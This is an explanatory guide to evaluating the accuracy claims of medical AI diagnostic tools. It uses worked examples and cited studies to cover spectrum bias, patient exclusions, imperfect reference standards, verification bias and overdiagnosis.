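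Sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% in the test set and 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80% in the clinic. Specificity is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90% in the test set and 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 72% = 82% in the clinic. Both fall because the mix of X-rays is different, while the tool's accuracy on each type of X-ray stays the same.

Among 10,000 clinic patients, 200 of whom have lung cancer, the tool now flags 160 people with cancer and 1,764 without. Its positive predictive value is 8.3%, down from the 15.5% calculated from the manufacturer's figures. Most of the fall comes from the lower specificity, because 98% of the patients do not have cancer. The lower sensitivity alone would have reduced the value to 14.0%, and the lower specificity alone to 9.3%.

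The comparison with the radiologists changes too. Reading alone, they also found 160 of the 200 cancers, but with only 294 false alarms. On the clinic's figures, the tool raises more false alarms without finding more cancers, so replacing the radiologists with it would be a mistake however much a patient values finding a cancer.

Recalculating the predictive value for the clinic's prevalence does not solve this problem, because the calculation still uses the inflated sensitivity and specificity. Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people attending an orthopaedic clinic, and reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. If 10% of a doctor's patients are infected, the doctor would expect 78% of positive results to be correct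 based on those figures. A second study, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which means only half of positive results are correct at the same prevalence.

### How large the effect is

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the effect in 184 studies of 218 tests. Studies that recruited people with the disease and a separate control group (a case-control design) had diagnostic odds ratios about three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds that a test flags someone with the disease divided by the odds that it flags someone without it. For the X-ray tool, it is 81 in the test set and about 18 in the clinic.

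The online Catalog of Bias summarises a later review of meta-analyses in its entry *Spectrum bias*. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had diagnostic odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies that recruited the usual range of patients. That estimate is based on only five studies, and its confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37, so there may be no inflation at all. Other case-control designs gave results similar to those of ordinary patient cohorts, so the bias seems to come mainly from choosing extreme patients.

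Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021) at the Mayo Clinic tested the effect on an AI tool in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*. They used records from 258,607 adults who had had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and then an ultrasound scan of the heart within 180 days. The tool was meant to detect severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves. They built one model from the whole spectrum, comparing severe cases with everyone else, including people with milder narrowing, and another from the extremes, comparing severe cases only with people who had no narrowing.

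| Model and patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-spectrum model, whole spectrum | 80% | 81% | 0.87 |
| Extreme-spectrum model, extremes only | 84% | 84% | 0.91 |
| Extreme-spectrum model, whole spectrum | 83% | 73% | 0.86 |

When the researchers tested the model trained on extremes on the full range of patients, its sensitivity barely changed, presumably because the cases were severe in both test sets. Its specificity fell by 11 points once the controls included people with milder narrowing. It ranked the full range of patients almost as well as the other model did (0.86 against 0.87), so most of its apparent superiority came from the choice of test patients. Tseng and colleagues say the effect may be modest in this example. It might be larger in a study that also selected its cases for severity.

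A model's measured sensitivity depends partly on how severe the patients' disease is. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* reports that a related ECG model, which looks for both moderate and severe stenosis, missed 17% of severe cases and 32% of moderate ones. Its overall sensitivity was 75%, but it would have been 83% in a study of severe cases alone.

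A buyer probably can't use a rule of thumb to correct hospital accuracy figures for use in general practice. In *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) compared 13 tests before and after referral, using 156 studies and leaving out ordinary case-control designs. None of the tests followed the usual expectation that a test will be less sensitive before referral, because disease is at an earlier stage, and more specific, because fewer of the other patients have similar-looking conditions. In unreferred patients, seven tests were more sensitive and less specific, two did better on both measures and four did worse on both. Ultrasound for sinusitis was 22 percentage points less sensitive before referral, while fits of coughing as a sign of whooping cough were 30 points more sensitive.

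The researchers suggest that general practitioners may treat a doubtful sign as positive when missing a cancer would be serious, and that inexperience with ultrasound may matter. They had few studies for some tests, and none of the 13 tests was an AI tool. Still, the result makes any standard correction hard to defend. Some chest clinics see more lung disease than general practices, so the X-ray tool's specificity could be higher in general practice than in a study at one of those clinics. The only way to find out is to study the tool in general practice patients.

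Recent reviews suggest that AI researchers choose patients well in some fields and poorly, or without saying how, in others. Of the 13 studies in the January 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, ten took consecutive patients from a screening population. Two were at high risk of bias because they left out a large share of routine screens. *Efficacy of AI Models in Detecting Heart Failure Using ECG Data* (2025) also covers 13 studies, but its reviewers rated the risk from patient selection as low in only three, high in one and unclear in nine. In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* that all 29 studies they found were retrospective and that 22 had a high or unclear overall risk of bias.

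An "unclear" rating should worry a buyer, because Lijmer and colleagues found that studies with no description of the patients had diagnostic odds ratios 1.4 times as high as studies with one.

### Patients left out of the study

Researchers can also make a test set easier by excluding difficult patients after recruiting a realistic group. Two British studies from March 2026 show how much this can matter for X-rays ordered by general practitioners. They are particularly useful because an earlier review for NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments and tests, found no study of AI software for these X-rays that met its criteria (*Evidence overview of Early value assessment*).

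*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Greater Manchester that estimated a commercial tool's specificity from 13,802 consecutive X-rays ordered by general practitioners and measured its sensitivity in a separate group of 1,282 patients from a cancer registry. With the researchers' preferred settings, the tool flagged 1,229 of the 1,282 cancers (95.9%) and had an estimated specificity of 79.1%.

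The cancer group excluded tumours that were invisible on the X-ray and those for which the original radiology report described no abnormality. The team argues that moving these X-rays up the queue would not have changed the patients' care, and it states that the sensitivity applies only to detectable cancers. A buyer who took 95.9% as the share of all lung cancers found would be misled. Bramley and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 20% of lung cancers do not show on a chest X-ray. At 20%, the tool's sensitivity for all lung cancers would be about 77% if it flagged none of the invisible cancers, or about 81% if it flagged them as often as X-rays overall (21.6%).

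The other study, the LungIMPACT trial, included the cancers that such a selection removes. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, followed patients after 93,326 X-rays, and doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients. Radiology reports had described 472 of these patients' X-rays as abnormal, and the AI tool agreed on 450 (95%). The reports had described the other 86 as normal, and the tool flagged 53 of them (62%). Its sensitivity was therefore 90% over all 558 cancers, but it would have been 95% in a test set limited to patients whose X-rays had been reported as abnormal. Such a test set would leave out the 86 patients with normal reports, who matter most to a hospital that wants a second reader. These percentages count any abnormality the tool found, whether or not it suggested cancer. AI was also available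 in both arms of the trial, so the reports and the tool's results may not have been independent.

Studies also commonly exclude poor images. Suppose that the X-ray tool cannot process 500 of the 10,000 X-rays, and that these include 20 of the 200 cancers, because frail patients find it harder to stand straight and hold their breath. If the tool finds 162 of the other 180 cancers, the researchers can report a sensitivity of 90%, but its sensitivity across all 200 cancers is 81%. Begg and McNeil (1988) listed the omission of uninterpretable tests among the biases in studies of new imaging methods.

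In *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* (2022), Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues ask researchers to report how many people's images the software could not analyse. They warn that this number may be hard to recover from an archive, because hospitals may have kept only the final image from several attempts.

Researchers may also drop uncertain cases, such as X-rays on which the experts disagreed. This removes the patients near the dividing line, with much the same effect as the Mayo Clinic's comparison of extremes. Other exclusions make the controls healthier. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a 2023 review of AI for lung nodules on CT scans, found that most studies rated high for bias in patient selection got that rating because they excluded people with lung diseases. For ECG tools, the difficult patients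 include those with pacemakers or an irregular heartbeat. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* describes four models for detecting a weakly pumping heart, all of which did worse in these patients. Patients whose diagnosis nobody checked are also often left out of the analysis, a problem that concerns the reference standard.

An exclusion is fair only if the clinic could apply it before knowing the diagnosis. A hospital can decide not to run the tool on people under 40, so a study may leave them out. The hospital cannot restrict the tool to cancers that are visible on the X-ray. It can recognise an unreadable image, but it still has to do something for that patient, and the analysis should count what it would do. For example, if a radiologist reads every rejected X-ray, the rejections add reading time but need not cause missed cancers.

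### When an enriched test set makes sense

An enriched test set contains a higher share of people with the condition than the clinic does. Researchers often have good reason to use one. Without enrichment, for example, the panel's study would need about 18,900 patients to reach its 378 cancers, and experts would have to review every X-ray.

Chalkidou and colleagues recommend a hybrid design for such cases. Researchers define a group of consecutive patients, include everyone in it with the disease, and add a random sample of those without it. For the X-ray tool, they could take all 378 cancers and 2,100 of the roughly 18,500 other patients, so the expert readers would have about 2,500 X-rays to review. Because the study includes every cancer and selects controls at random, the mix of large and small tumours, and of clear and diseased lungs, stays realistic. Rare lung conditions may still be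 missing from the smaller control group.

Because 15% of the X-rays in this set show cancer, the researchers have to recalculate the predictive values at the clinic's own prevalence. In LungIMPACT the prevalence was 0.6%. At that prevalence, the X-ray tool's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 82% in the clinic would give it a positive predictive value of only 2.6%.

Enrichment is also reasonable for measuring a tool's performance on one rare type of tumour, if researchers report that result separately. Even a comparison of severe cases with healthy people is useful early in development, because a tool that fails it can be abandoned before much money is spent. Passing it is weak evidence, because almost any test can pass.

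### Groups missing from the data

A tool can perform well overall but poorly in a smaller group. Suppose that 12% of the cancers in the test set come from patients in ethnic minorities, and that the tool finds 65% of their cancers and 93% of everyone else's. Its overall sensitivity is still about 90%. Reporting the groups separately would reveal a gap this large, but smaller gaps are hard to detect. If the test set has 378 cancers, only about 45 come from these patients. If the tool found 40 of those 45, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 77% to 95%, too wide to show that it meets a minimum of 85%. A hospital that serves many such patients needs a study that deliberately recruits more of them.

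Some patient groups are often underrepresented in real data. The ECG model for moderate and severe aortic stenosis came from three centres in different parts of the United States, yet 88% of the patients were white. Poorer patients may also be scarce in electronic records because they have had fewer tests. *Clinical significance, challenges and limitations in using artificial intelligence for electrocardiography-based diagnosis* warns that a system may treat their low use of health care as a low rate of disease. Chalkidou and colleagues want test sets to report age, sex, race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, and to include people at different levels of risk, such as women with dense breasts in breast screening.

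Findings that are normal in children or pregnant patients may be abnormal in other adults. A healthy infant's thymus, a gland in the upper chest, can resemble a mass on an X-ray. Pregnancy raises the level of D-dimer, a blood marker that doctors use to help rule out clots. A study of other adults therefore gives little idea of how a tool would handle either group. If that is the only evidence, the manufacturer should exclude both groups from the intended use, and the hospital should stop the software from running on their results. This protects them from a tool that hasn't been tested on them but also denies them any benefit from it, so a hospital that treats many children has reason to press for a separate study with its own sample size.

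### Signs of spectrum bias in a paper

A reader can often spot the problem from the methods section and the table of patient characteristics:

- The researchers recruited people with and without the condition from different places or in different years.
- They describe the controls as healthy or normal, or do not mention what other illnesses the controls had.
- Half of the patients had the condition, although it is rare in the clinic, and the researchers calculated predictive values directly from that mix.
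- They give no breakdown of the cases by stage, size or severity, which Usher-Smith and colleagues note that the STARD reporting checklist asks for.
- They excluded poor images, unclear diagnoses or other diseases of the same organ without saying how many patients this removed.
- The sensitivity is higher than the type of image seems to allow. *Evaluation of imaging techniques for early detection of intrathoracic cancers* (a 2025 review) describes a study of about 9,000 people with symptoms in which ordinary chest X-rays detected 75.4% of the lung cancers diagnosed within a year. A tool that reports 95% may be excellent, but the reader should check whether its test set contained only visible tumours.

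If cases are older than controls, a program that can estimate age from an X-ray might score well partly by recognising age. AI can already estimate a person's age and sex from an ECG. In the Manchester study, the patients with cancer had a mean age of 71, compared with 60 for patients in general. Some gap is normal because lung cancer is more common in older people, but researchers can check whether age affects the results by comparing patients of similar ages.

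Sensitivity and specificity from separate papers are a poor basis for choosing between products, because the product with the weaker figures may have been tested on patients who were harder to diagnose. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Tools Show Wide Accuracy Gap in UK Study* describes a fairer comparison. Researchers ran seven commercial tools on the same set of more than 5,000 X-rays from primary care patients at a single site, and found that the tools' accuracy differed widely.

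If a manufacturer has only an unrepresentative test set, a buyer can ask for the results by tumour size and type of control, then recalculate the X-ray tool's accuracy for the hospital's own mix of patients. The hospital can estimate that mix from the X-rays of the last few hundred patients it diagnosed with lung cancer, including those whose X-rays it had reported as normal, and from a random sample of X-rays from patients without cancer. The result is an estimate, because patients can differ in ways these categories miss, but it is a better guide than the manufacturer's 90%. A manufacturer that cannot supply the breakdown probably does not know how its tool performs on small cancers.

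## Deciding what counts as the correct diagnosis

The manufacturer of the chest X-ray tool can break its results down by tumour size only if the study team has worked out which patients had cancer. The team does this with a reference standard, and every standard in common use misclassifies some patients. These errors can make a tool look worse or better than it is.

### What each standard gets wrong

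| Reference standard | How it settles the diagnosis | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | A pathologist examines a biopsy | Only patients with a suspicious finding have one, and pathologists disagree about borderline samples |
| Follow-up | Researchers look for a diagnosis in later records | Slow cancers may not surface in time, and some that do surface were not visible on the day of the test |
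| Expert panel | Several clinicians review the patient's data | Members may share a blind spot or defer to a forceful colleague |
| Billing codes | A program searches for the code for the disease | A clinic may enter the code for a suspicion, and a diagnosis made elsewhere may be missing |
| Labels extracted from reports | Software reads the radiology or pathology report | The software misreads some reports and repeats whatever their authors missed |
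| Structured interview | A trained interviewer asks fixed questions about symptoms | Patients may answer differently on another day or leave things out |

Developers can cheaply extract huge numbers of labels from reports, but using them as the correct diagnosis assumes that the original reader made no mistakes. In the LungIMPACT trial, 86 patients with cancer had normal reports. Labels taken from those reports would have classified all 86 as healthy, and the 53 whom the AI tool flagged would have counted as false alarms.

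Extracting labels from medical records adds errors. For *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, a physician checked 200 labels that a set of rules had produced from hospital notes and judged 40 of them wrong. Those labels described the order of events, so the 20% error rate does not carry over to diagnoses, but a buyer can ask whether anyone made a similar check. Some developers knowingly accept errors. *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding* (November 2026) describes "inaccurate labeling", a method that gives every pathology report the patient's overall cancer status, so a cancer patient's report on a harmless mole would be labelled as cancer. The researchers also tried using only reports written within 7 or 30 days of the diagnosis.

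Follow-up has a different weakness, which is that it can count cancers that showed no sign on the original image. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) studied 119 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between one screening round and the next. Radiologists who looked back at the earlier mammograms found no sign of cancer in 82 cases (68.9%). Like lung tumours that do not show on an X-ray, these cancers count as misses when measuring how many women screening fails, but not when measuring how well the software reads an image.

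### When the standard and the tool err separately

Suppose the X-ray tool has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 200 of 10,000 patients have lung cancer. The study's reference standard is a panel that reviews records and scans. The panel recognises 90% of the cancers and clears 98% of the patients without cancer, and its mistakes are independent of the tool's.

| True state and tool's result | Panel says cancer | Panel says no cancer |
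|---|---|---|
| Cancer, flagged | 162 | 18 |
| Cancer, cleared | 18 | 2 |
| No cancer, flagged | 20 | 960 |
| No cancer, cleared | 176 | 8,644 |
| Total | 376 | 9,624 |

The study team sees only the panel's verdicts. The tool flagged 182 of the 376 patients whom the panel believes to have cancer, so its apparent sensitivity is 48%. Its apparent specificity, 8,646/9,624, is still about 90%. In general,

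apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × SeR + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × (1 − SpR)] / [p × SeR + (1 − p) × (1 − SpR)],

where p is the prevalence, Se and Sp are the tool's true sensitivity and specificity, and SeR and SpR are those of the reference standard.

Nearly all of the error in the tool's apparent sensitivity comes from the panel's false positives. The panel wrongly labels only 2% of the people without cancer, but they outnumber the people with cancer by 49 to 1, so more than half of the people it labels as having cancer do not have it. If the panel still missed 10% of cancers but never mislabelled a healthy person, the tool's apparent sensitivity would be 90%. With the original panel, it would be 88% in a test set where half the patients had cancer. A standard that is adequate for an enriched test set can therefore be useless in a realistic one. At 2% prevalence, even a perfect tool would have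 an apparent sensitivity of 48%, so the study could not use sensitivity to distinguish this tool from a perfect one.

If the standard's accuracy is known, statisticians can correct for its errors. The tool flagged 1,160 patients, and the panel called 182 of them cancer. A panel with 98% specificity would call about 23 of any 1,160 patients cancer even if none had it. Subtracting these and dividing by 0.88 (the panel's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1) gives 180 real cancers among the flagged patients. The same steps applied to all 10,000 patients give 200, so the tool's true sensitivity is 180/200, or 90%. But if the team believed the panel's specificity to be 99%, they would calculate a sensitivity of 62%. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, found seven such correction methods, one of which gives an upper and a lower limit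 instead of a single figure. Reporting limits is more honest when nobody knows the standard's accuracy to within a percentage point.

### When they make the same mistakes

Suppose the developer trained the tool on labels from the panel's own members. If the members tend to mistake old scars for tumours, the tool has learned to do so too. Its true sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, but it finds the same 180 cancers as the panel, misses the same 20, and flags 176 of the 196 healthy people whom the panel wrongly labels as having cancer. Its apparent sensitivity is (180 + 176)/376, or 95%, and its apparent specificity is 92%.

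The figure is 48% or 95% depending only on whether the tool's mistakes coincide with the panel's. A high figure measured against the readers who supplied the training labels is therefore weak evidence, and a test set from another hospital does not help if readers with the same habits labelled it. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI, points out that if doctors have long underdiagnosed a disease in one group of patients, a model that also underdiagnoses it will look accurate, while a model that finds the missed cases will seem to raise false alarms. The test labels should therefore come from something the readers did not produce, such as a CT scan followed by a biopsy.

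### How far experts disagree

A biopsy diagnosis also depends on the pathologist who reads it. *Seeing the random forest through the decision trees*, a review of machine learning in pathology, describes disagreement between pathologists, and between one pathologist's own readings, as inherent to the work. The size of the problem depends on the diagnostic question. *Lost in digitization* cites a study in which pathologists overinterpreted 3% of breast biopsies as invasive cancer on digital slides and 2% under a microscope. In the worked example, an error rate of 2% was enough to halve the apparent sensitivity.

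*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (July 2026) compared a program for prostate biopsies with the consensus of 11 pathologists, using the judgement of two specialists in urological pathology as the correct diagnosis. The specialists found cancer on 109 of 150 slides. The program flagged all 109, and the consensus missed two, both with small areas of low-grade cancer. If the study had used the 11 pathologists' consensus as the correct diagnosis, those two detections would have counted as false alarms.

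Researchers usually handle such disagreements by adding readers and by adjudication (settling differences through discussion or a senior colleague's decision). Extra readers help a great deal if their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three readers who each match the panel's 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would have about 97% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Measured against that vote, the X-ray tool's apparent sensitivity would be 85% instead of 48%. But if all three readers mistake the same scar for a tumour, the vote will be wrong too, and a CT scan is needed to correct it.

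*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found wide variation in how 167 datasets used to test AI on eye images were labelled. Of these, 29 had one grader, 43 had two, and 41 had three or more. The number was not specified for the other 54. Some teams settled disagreements by majority vote, some by discussion, and others by asking a senior clinician. Two retinal tools with the same published sensitivity may therefore have been tested against quite different standards.

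### Patients whose diagnosis nobody checks

Even an excellent reference standard can mislead if only some patients receive it. CT scans cost money and expose patients to radiation, so a team might scan all 1,160 patients the X-ray tool flagged but only 5% of the 8,840 it cleared. Those 442 scans would find, on average, one of the 20 cancers the tool missed.

| | Cancer on CT | No cancer on CT |
|---|---|---|
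| Flagged and scanned | 180 | 980 |
| Cleared and scanned | 1 | 441 |

Among the scanned patients alone, sensitivity is 180/181, or 99.4%, and specificity is 441/1,421, or 31%. This distortion is called partial verification bias. Weighting each scanned patient by the number of patients they represent corrects it. Each cleared patient who was scanned represents 20 cleared patients, so the one cancer found among them counts as 20 and the 441 clear scans count as 8,820, which returns both measures to 90%. Begg and Greenes devised a correction of this kind, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends it to three screening tests and applies it to prostate cancer.

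The correction assumes that the scanned patients are like the unscanned ones. If doctors chose the 442 because they looked ill, and 10 of them had cancer, the weighting would turn 10 missed cancers into 200 and give a sensitivity of 47%. The estimate also depends on a very small number of missed cancers. A random 5% sample has a 36% chance of finding no missed cancers, which gives a corrected sensitivity of 100%, and a 19% chance of finding two, which gives 82%. The simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* show the same problem when there are few false negatives. Scanning half of the cleared patients would take 4,420 scans and would be expected to find ten missed cancers.

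A cheaper plan is to scan the flagged patients and check the medical records of the rest after a year. This is called differential verification because the two groups are checked against different standards. If 12 of the 20 missed cancers are found within the year, sensitivity appears to be 180/192, or 94%. A longer follow-up would catch more of the other eight but would also count tumours that began after the X-ray. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of PIOPED, a study of a lung scan for pulmonary embolism. Of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had angiography. For the other 74, the researchers relied on finding no sign of an embolism during follow-up. A small clot that dissolved by itself could count as an embolism in a patient who had angiography but not in one who was only followed up.

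### When the tool helps to decide the answer

Incorporation bias arises when the result of the test being evaluated forms part of the reference standard. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study of commercial AI software for X-rays of dogs and cats on these grounds. The study defined the correct answer as the median opinion of the radiologists and the AI itself, with fewer than six radiologists per case on average. If two radiologists and the software voted, the software would be right by definition whenever the radiologists disagreed.

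The AI tool can also influence the reference diagnosis in less obvious ways. Some of the eye studies used a single grader and rechecked only the images on which the grader and the AI disagreed. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that this method, called discrepancy analysis, is generally not recommended because its estimates are biased. The size of the bias depends on whether the tool and the human graders make the same mistakes. In the example where the panel's and the tool's mistakes are unrelated, an infallible adjudicator who reviewed only their disagreements would bring the apparent sensitivity to 92%, close to the truth. Where the tool was trained on the panel's labels, the same adjudicator would bring it to 100%, because nobody would recheck the cancers that both had missed or the scars that both had called tumours. Rechecking a random sample of the cases on which they agree would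 expose such errors.

Seeing the tool's output may also bias a panel's diagnosis towards it. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies that used panels. Only 53 reported anything about which results the panel could see, and 23 of those withheld the result of the test being evaluated. Two had their panels diagnose each patient once without that result and once with it, which directly measures its influence.

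### Psychiatric assessment

No tissue sample or scan confirms depression, so the reference standard is a clinician's judgement or the patient's own account. The largest tests of how consistently clinicians make that judgement were the field trials for DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports results from 11 academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when clinicians agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

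| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Range between sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75–0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27–0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.13–0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |

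If two clinicians each give a diagnosis to the same share p of patients, the chance that the second confirms the first's positive diagnosis is p + kappa × (1 − p). At the depression sites, about 30% of adults were diagnosed with depression and kappa was 0.28, so the chance was 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70, or about 50%. For autism it was about 76%. A depression tool as good as a second clinician would therefore have an apparent sensitivity of only about 50% when tested against one clinician's diagnosis.

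*The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* records that these low figures drew criticism. Regier and colleagues had expected lower agreement than in earlier trials, which had used selected patients and highly trained interviewers. Regier's team included people with several disorders at once, as ordinary clinics do. One clinician might diagnose depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder in the same patient, while another attributed all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress. The criteria for depression had not changed since the previous edition, so new wording was not the cause. This defence is fair, but it doesn't help someone buying a tool, because the tool will be used in ordinary clinics.

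Structured interviews remove some of the variation between clinicians but do not guarantee a stable diagnosis. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers questioned 60 people twice, about nine days apart. Agreement between the two interviews (kappa) was 0.90 for post-traumatic stress disorder but 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

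Most AI tools for depression have not been tested against even this standard. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) pooled 105 studies of programs that detect depression from a person's voice. The studies' best results averaged 84% sensitivity and 83% specificity, and their worst averaged 63% and 60%. In 51 of the studies, "depressed" meant a score above a cut-off on the Patient Health Questionnaire, a short form that patients fill in themselves. Another 23 used a similar form, the Beck Depression Inventory, and few used a diagnostic interview. The most popular public dataset consists of 189 conversations between volunteers and a virtual interviewer, labelled by questionnaire.

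Maran and colleagues point out that such a tool predicts a questionnaire score, not a diagnosis. If 100 of 1,000 patients in general practice are depressed and the questionnaire has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, it would label 220 people depressed, of whom 85 are. A voice tool that reproduced the questionnaire perfectly would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, yet 61% of the people it flagged would not be depressed. A clinic could also hand out the questionnaire instead. It is therefore surprising that the reviewers judged the reference standard appropriate in 96 of the 105 studies.

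A comparison of accuracy between a language-based tool and the questionnaire is sounder if both are checked against a diagnostic interview. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, an April 2026 review, concludes that the best text models are as good as the questionnaire for screening, but that models combining text and speech clearly lost accuracy on outside data.

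Autism tools have had better trials, partly because specialists agree more often about autism. EarliPoint, which the FDA cleared in 2022, tracks where a toddler looks during about 12 minutes of video. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of authorised products, describes a trial of EarliPoint in 475 children aged 16 to 30 months, with a specialist's diagnosis as the reference standard. Sensitivity was 71.0% and specificity 80.7%. Among the 335 children whose diagnosis the specialists were confident about, sensitivity was 78.0% and specificity 85.4%. If autism was about as common among the other 140 children as among these 335, the tool agreed with the specialists on only about 63% of the 140.

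Nobody can tell from these data how much of that drop comes from errors by the tool and how much from specialists guessing. But a clinic cannot know beforehand which children the specialists will disagree about, so it should plan on 71% and 81%. *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism* quotes the higher pair as the trial's result without mentioning the selection. The trial's lead and senior authors co-founded the company that makes the device and hold shares in it.

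Canvas Dx, another authorised aid, uses a parent's answers, an analyst's rating of home videos and a questionnaire completed by the child's clinician, according to *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (November 2026). It gives no result when confidence is too low. In one real-world study of 124 children, it gave a result for 60.5%, with a positive predictive value of 94.4% in that group. That value excludes the 49 children who received no result. If the clinician who completed the questionnaire later makes the diagnosis used as the reference standard, a mistaken impression of the child will influence both the tool's result and the diagnosis it is checked against.

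### Overdiagnosis built into the labels

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. It differs from a false positive because the cells meet the pathologist's definition of cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives estimates for breast cancer from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method. *The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians* cites 18–25% in studies of lung cancer screening.

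Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argued that AI could make this worse. They explain how in a Miami Herald article, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*. Developers train programs on images that pathologists have labelled "cancer" or "not cancer", and the programs then find subtler abnormalities than radiologists do. More patients have biopsies, and pathologists judge more samples from the grey area, where they disagree most and where a cancer is least likely to do harm. Cancer World's *artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* quotes Adamson as saying that machine learning does not solve the central problem, "the lack of a histopathological gold standard."

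An accuracy study that uses tissue diagnosis as its standard will not reveal overdiagnosis and may give a higher score to the tool that causes more of it. Suppose that 40 of the 200 lung cancers in a study would never have harmed anyone. Tool A finds all 40 of these and 140 of the 160 dangerous ones, while Tool B finds 10 of the 40 and 150 of the 160. Measured against tissue diagnosis, A has a sensitivity of 90% and B only 80%, yet B finds more of the dangerous cancers and leads to less needless treatment.

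Adamson and Welch propose that a diverse panel of pathologists label each biopsy according to whether they all agree that it is cancer, all agree that it is not, or disagree. Patients whose biopsies divide the panel might then consider less invasive treatment. *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions* discusses the proposal for melanoma. It warns that oversimplified categories could keep algorithms from revealing anything new about the disease, and lists other ways to firm up a diagnosis, including photographs of the lesion, special stains and molecular tests. Pathologists can also all agree on a cancer that would never have grown, so the disagreement category captures doubtful samples but misses some overdiagnosis.

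Others reply that the extra cancers AI finds are real and that patients benefit from treating them early. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a July 2026 statement by an expert panel, cites MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel takes as a sign of benefit. This is weak evidence, because many overdiagnosed cancers are also small and have not spread. The 12% fall in interval cancers is better evidence, because those cancers came to light between screening rounds, but the fall was not statistically significant. Only a trial that tracks patients' later health can settle the question.

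### What to accept when no good standard exists

A carefully run panel is usually the most practical choice. Bertens and colleagues found that 67 of their 81 studies (83%) left out key information about how the panel worked, and that almost half of the panels whose size was known had only two members. A buyer should expect at least three members from different specialties, none of whom helped label the tool's training data or sees its output. The buyer should also expect members to record their own verdicts before any discussion, because *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes how strong personalities can sway a consensus meeting. Separate verdicts also let the team publish how often members disagreed.

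Researchers can instead combine several imperfect tests into a composite reference standard, using a rule fixed in advance. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* gives the example of pneumococcal pneumonia, for which researchers combine blood and sputum cultures. The choice of rule affects the tool's measured sensitivity. If the study of the X-ray tool had two independent standards, each as accurate as the panel in the worked example, the tool's apparent sensitivity would be 37% if either standard were enough to count a patient as having cancer, and 88% if both were required.

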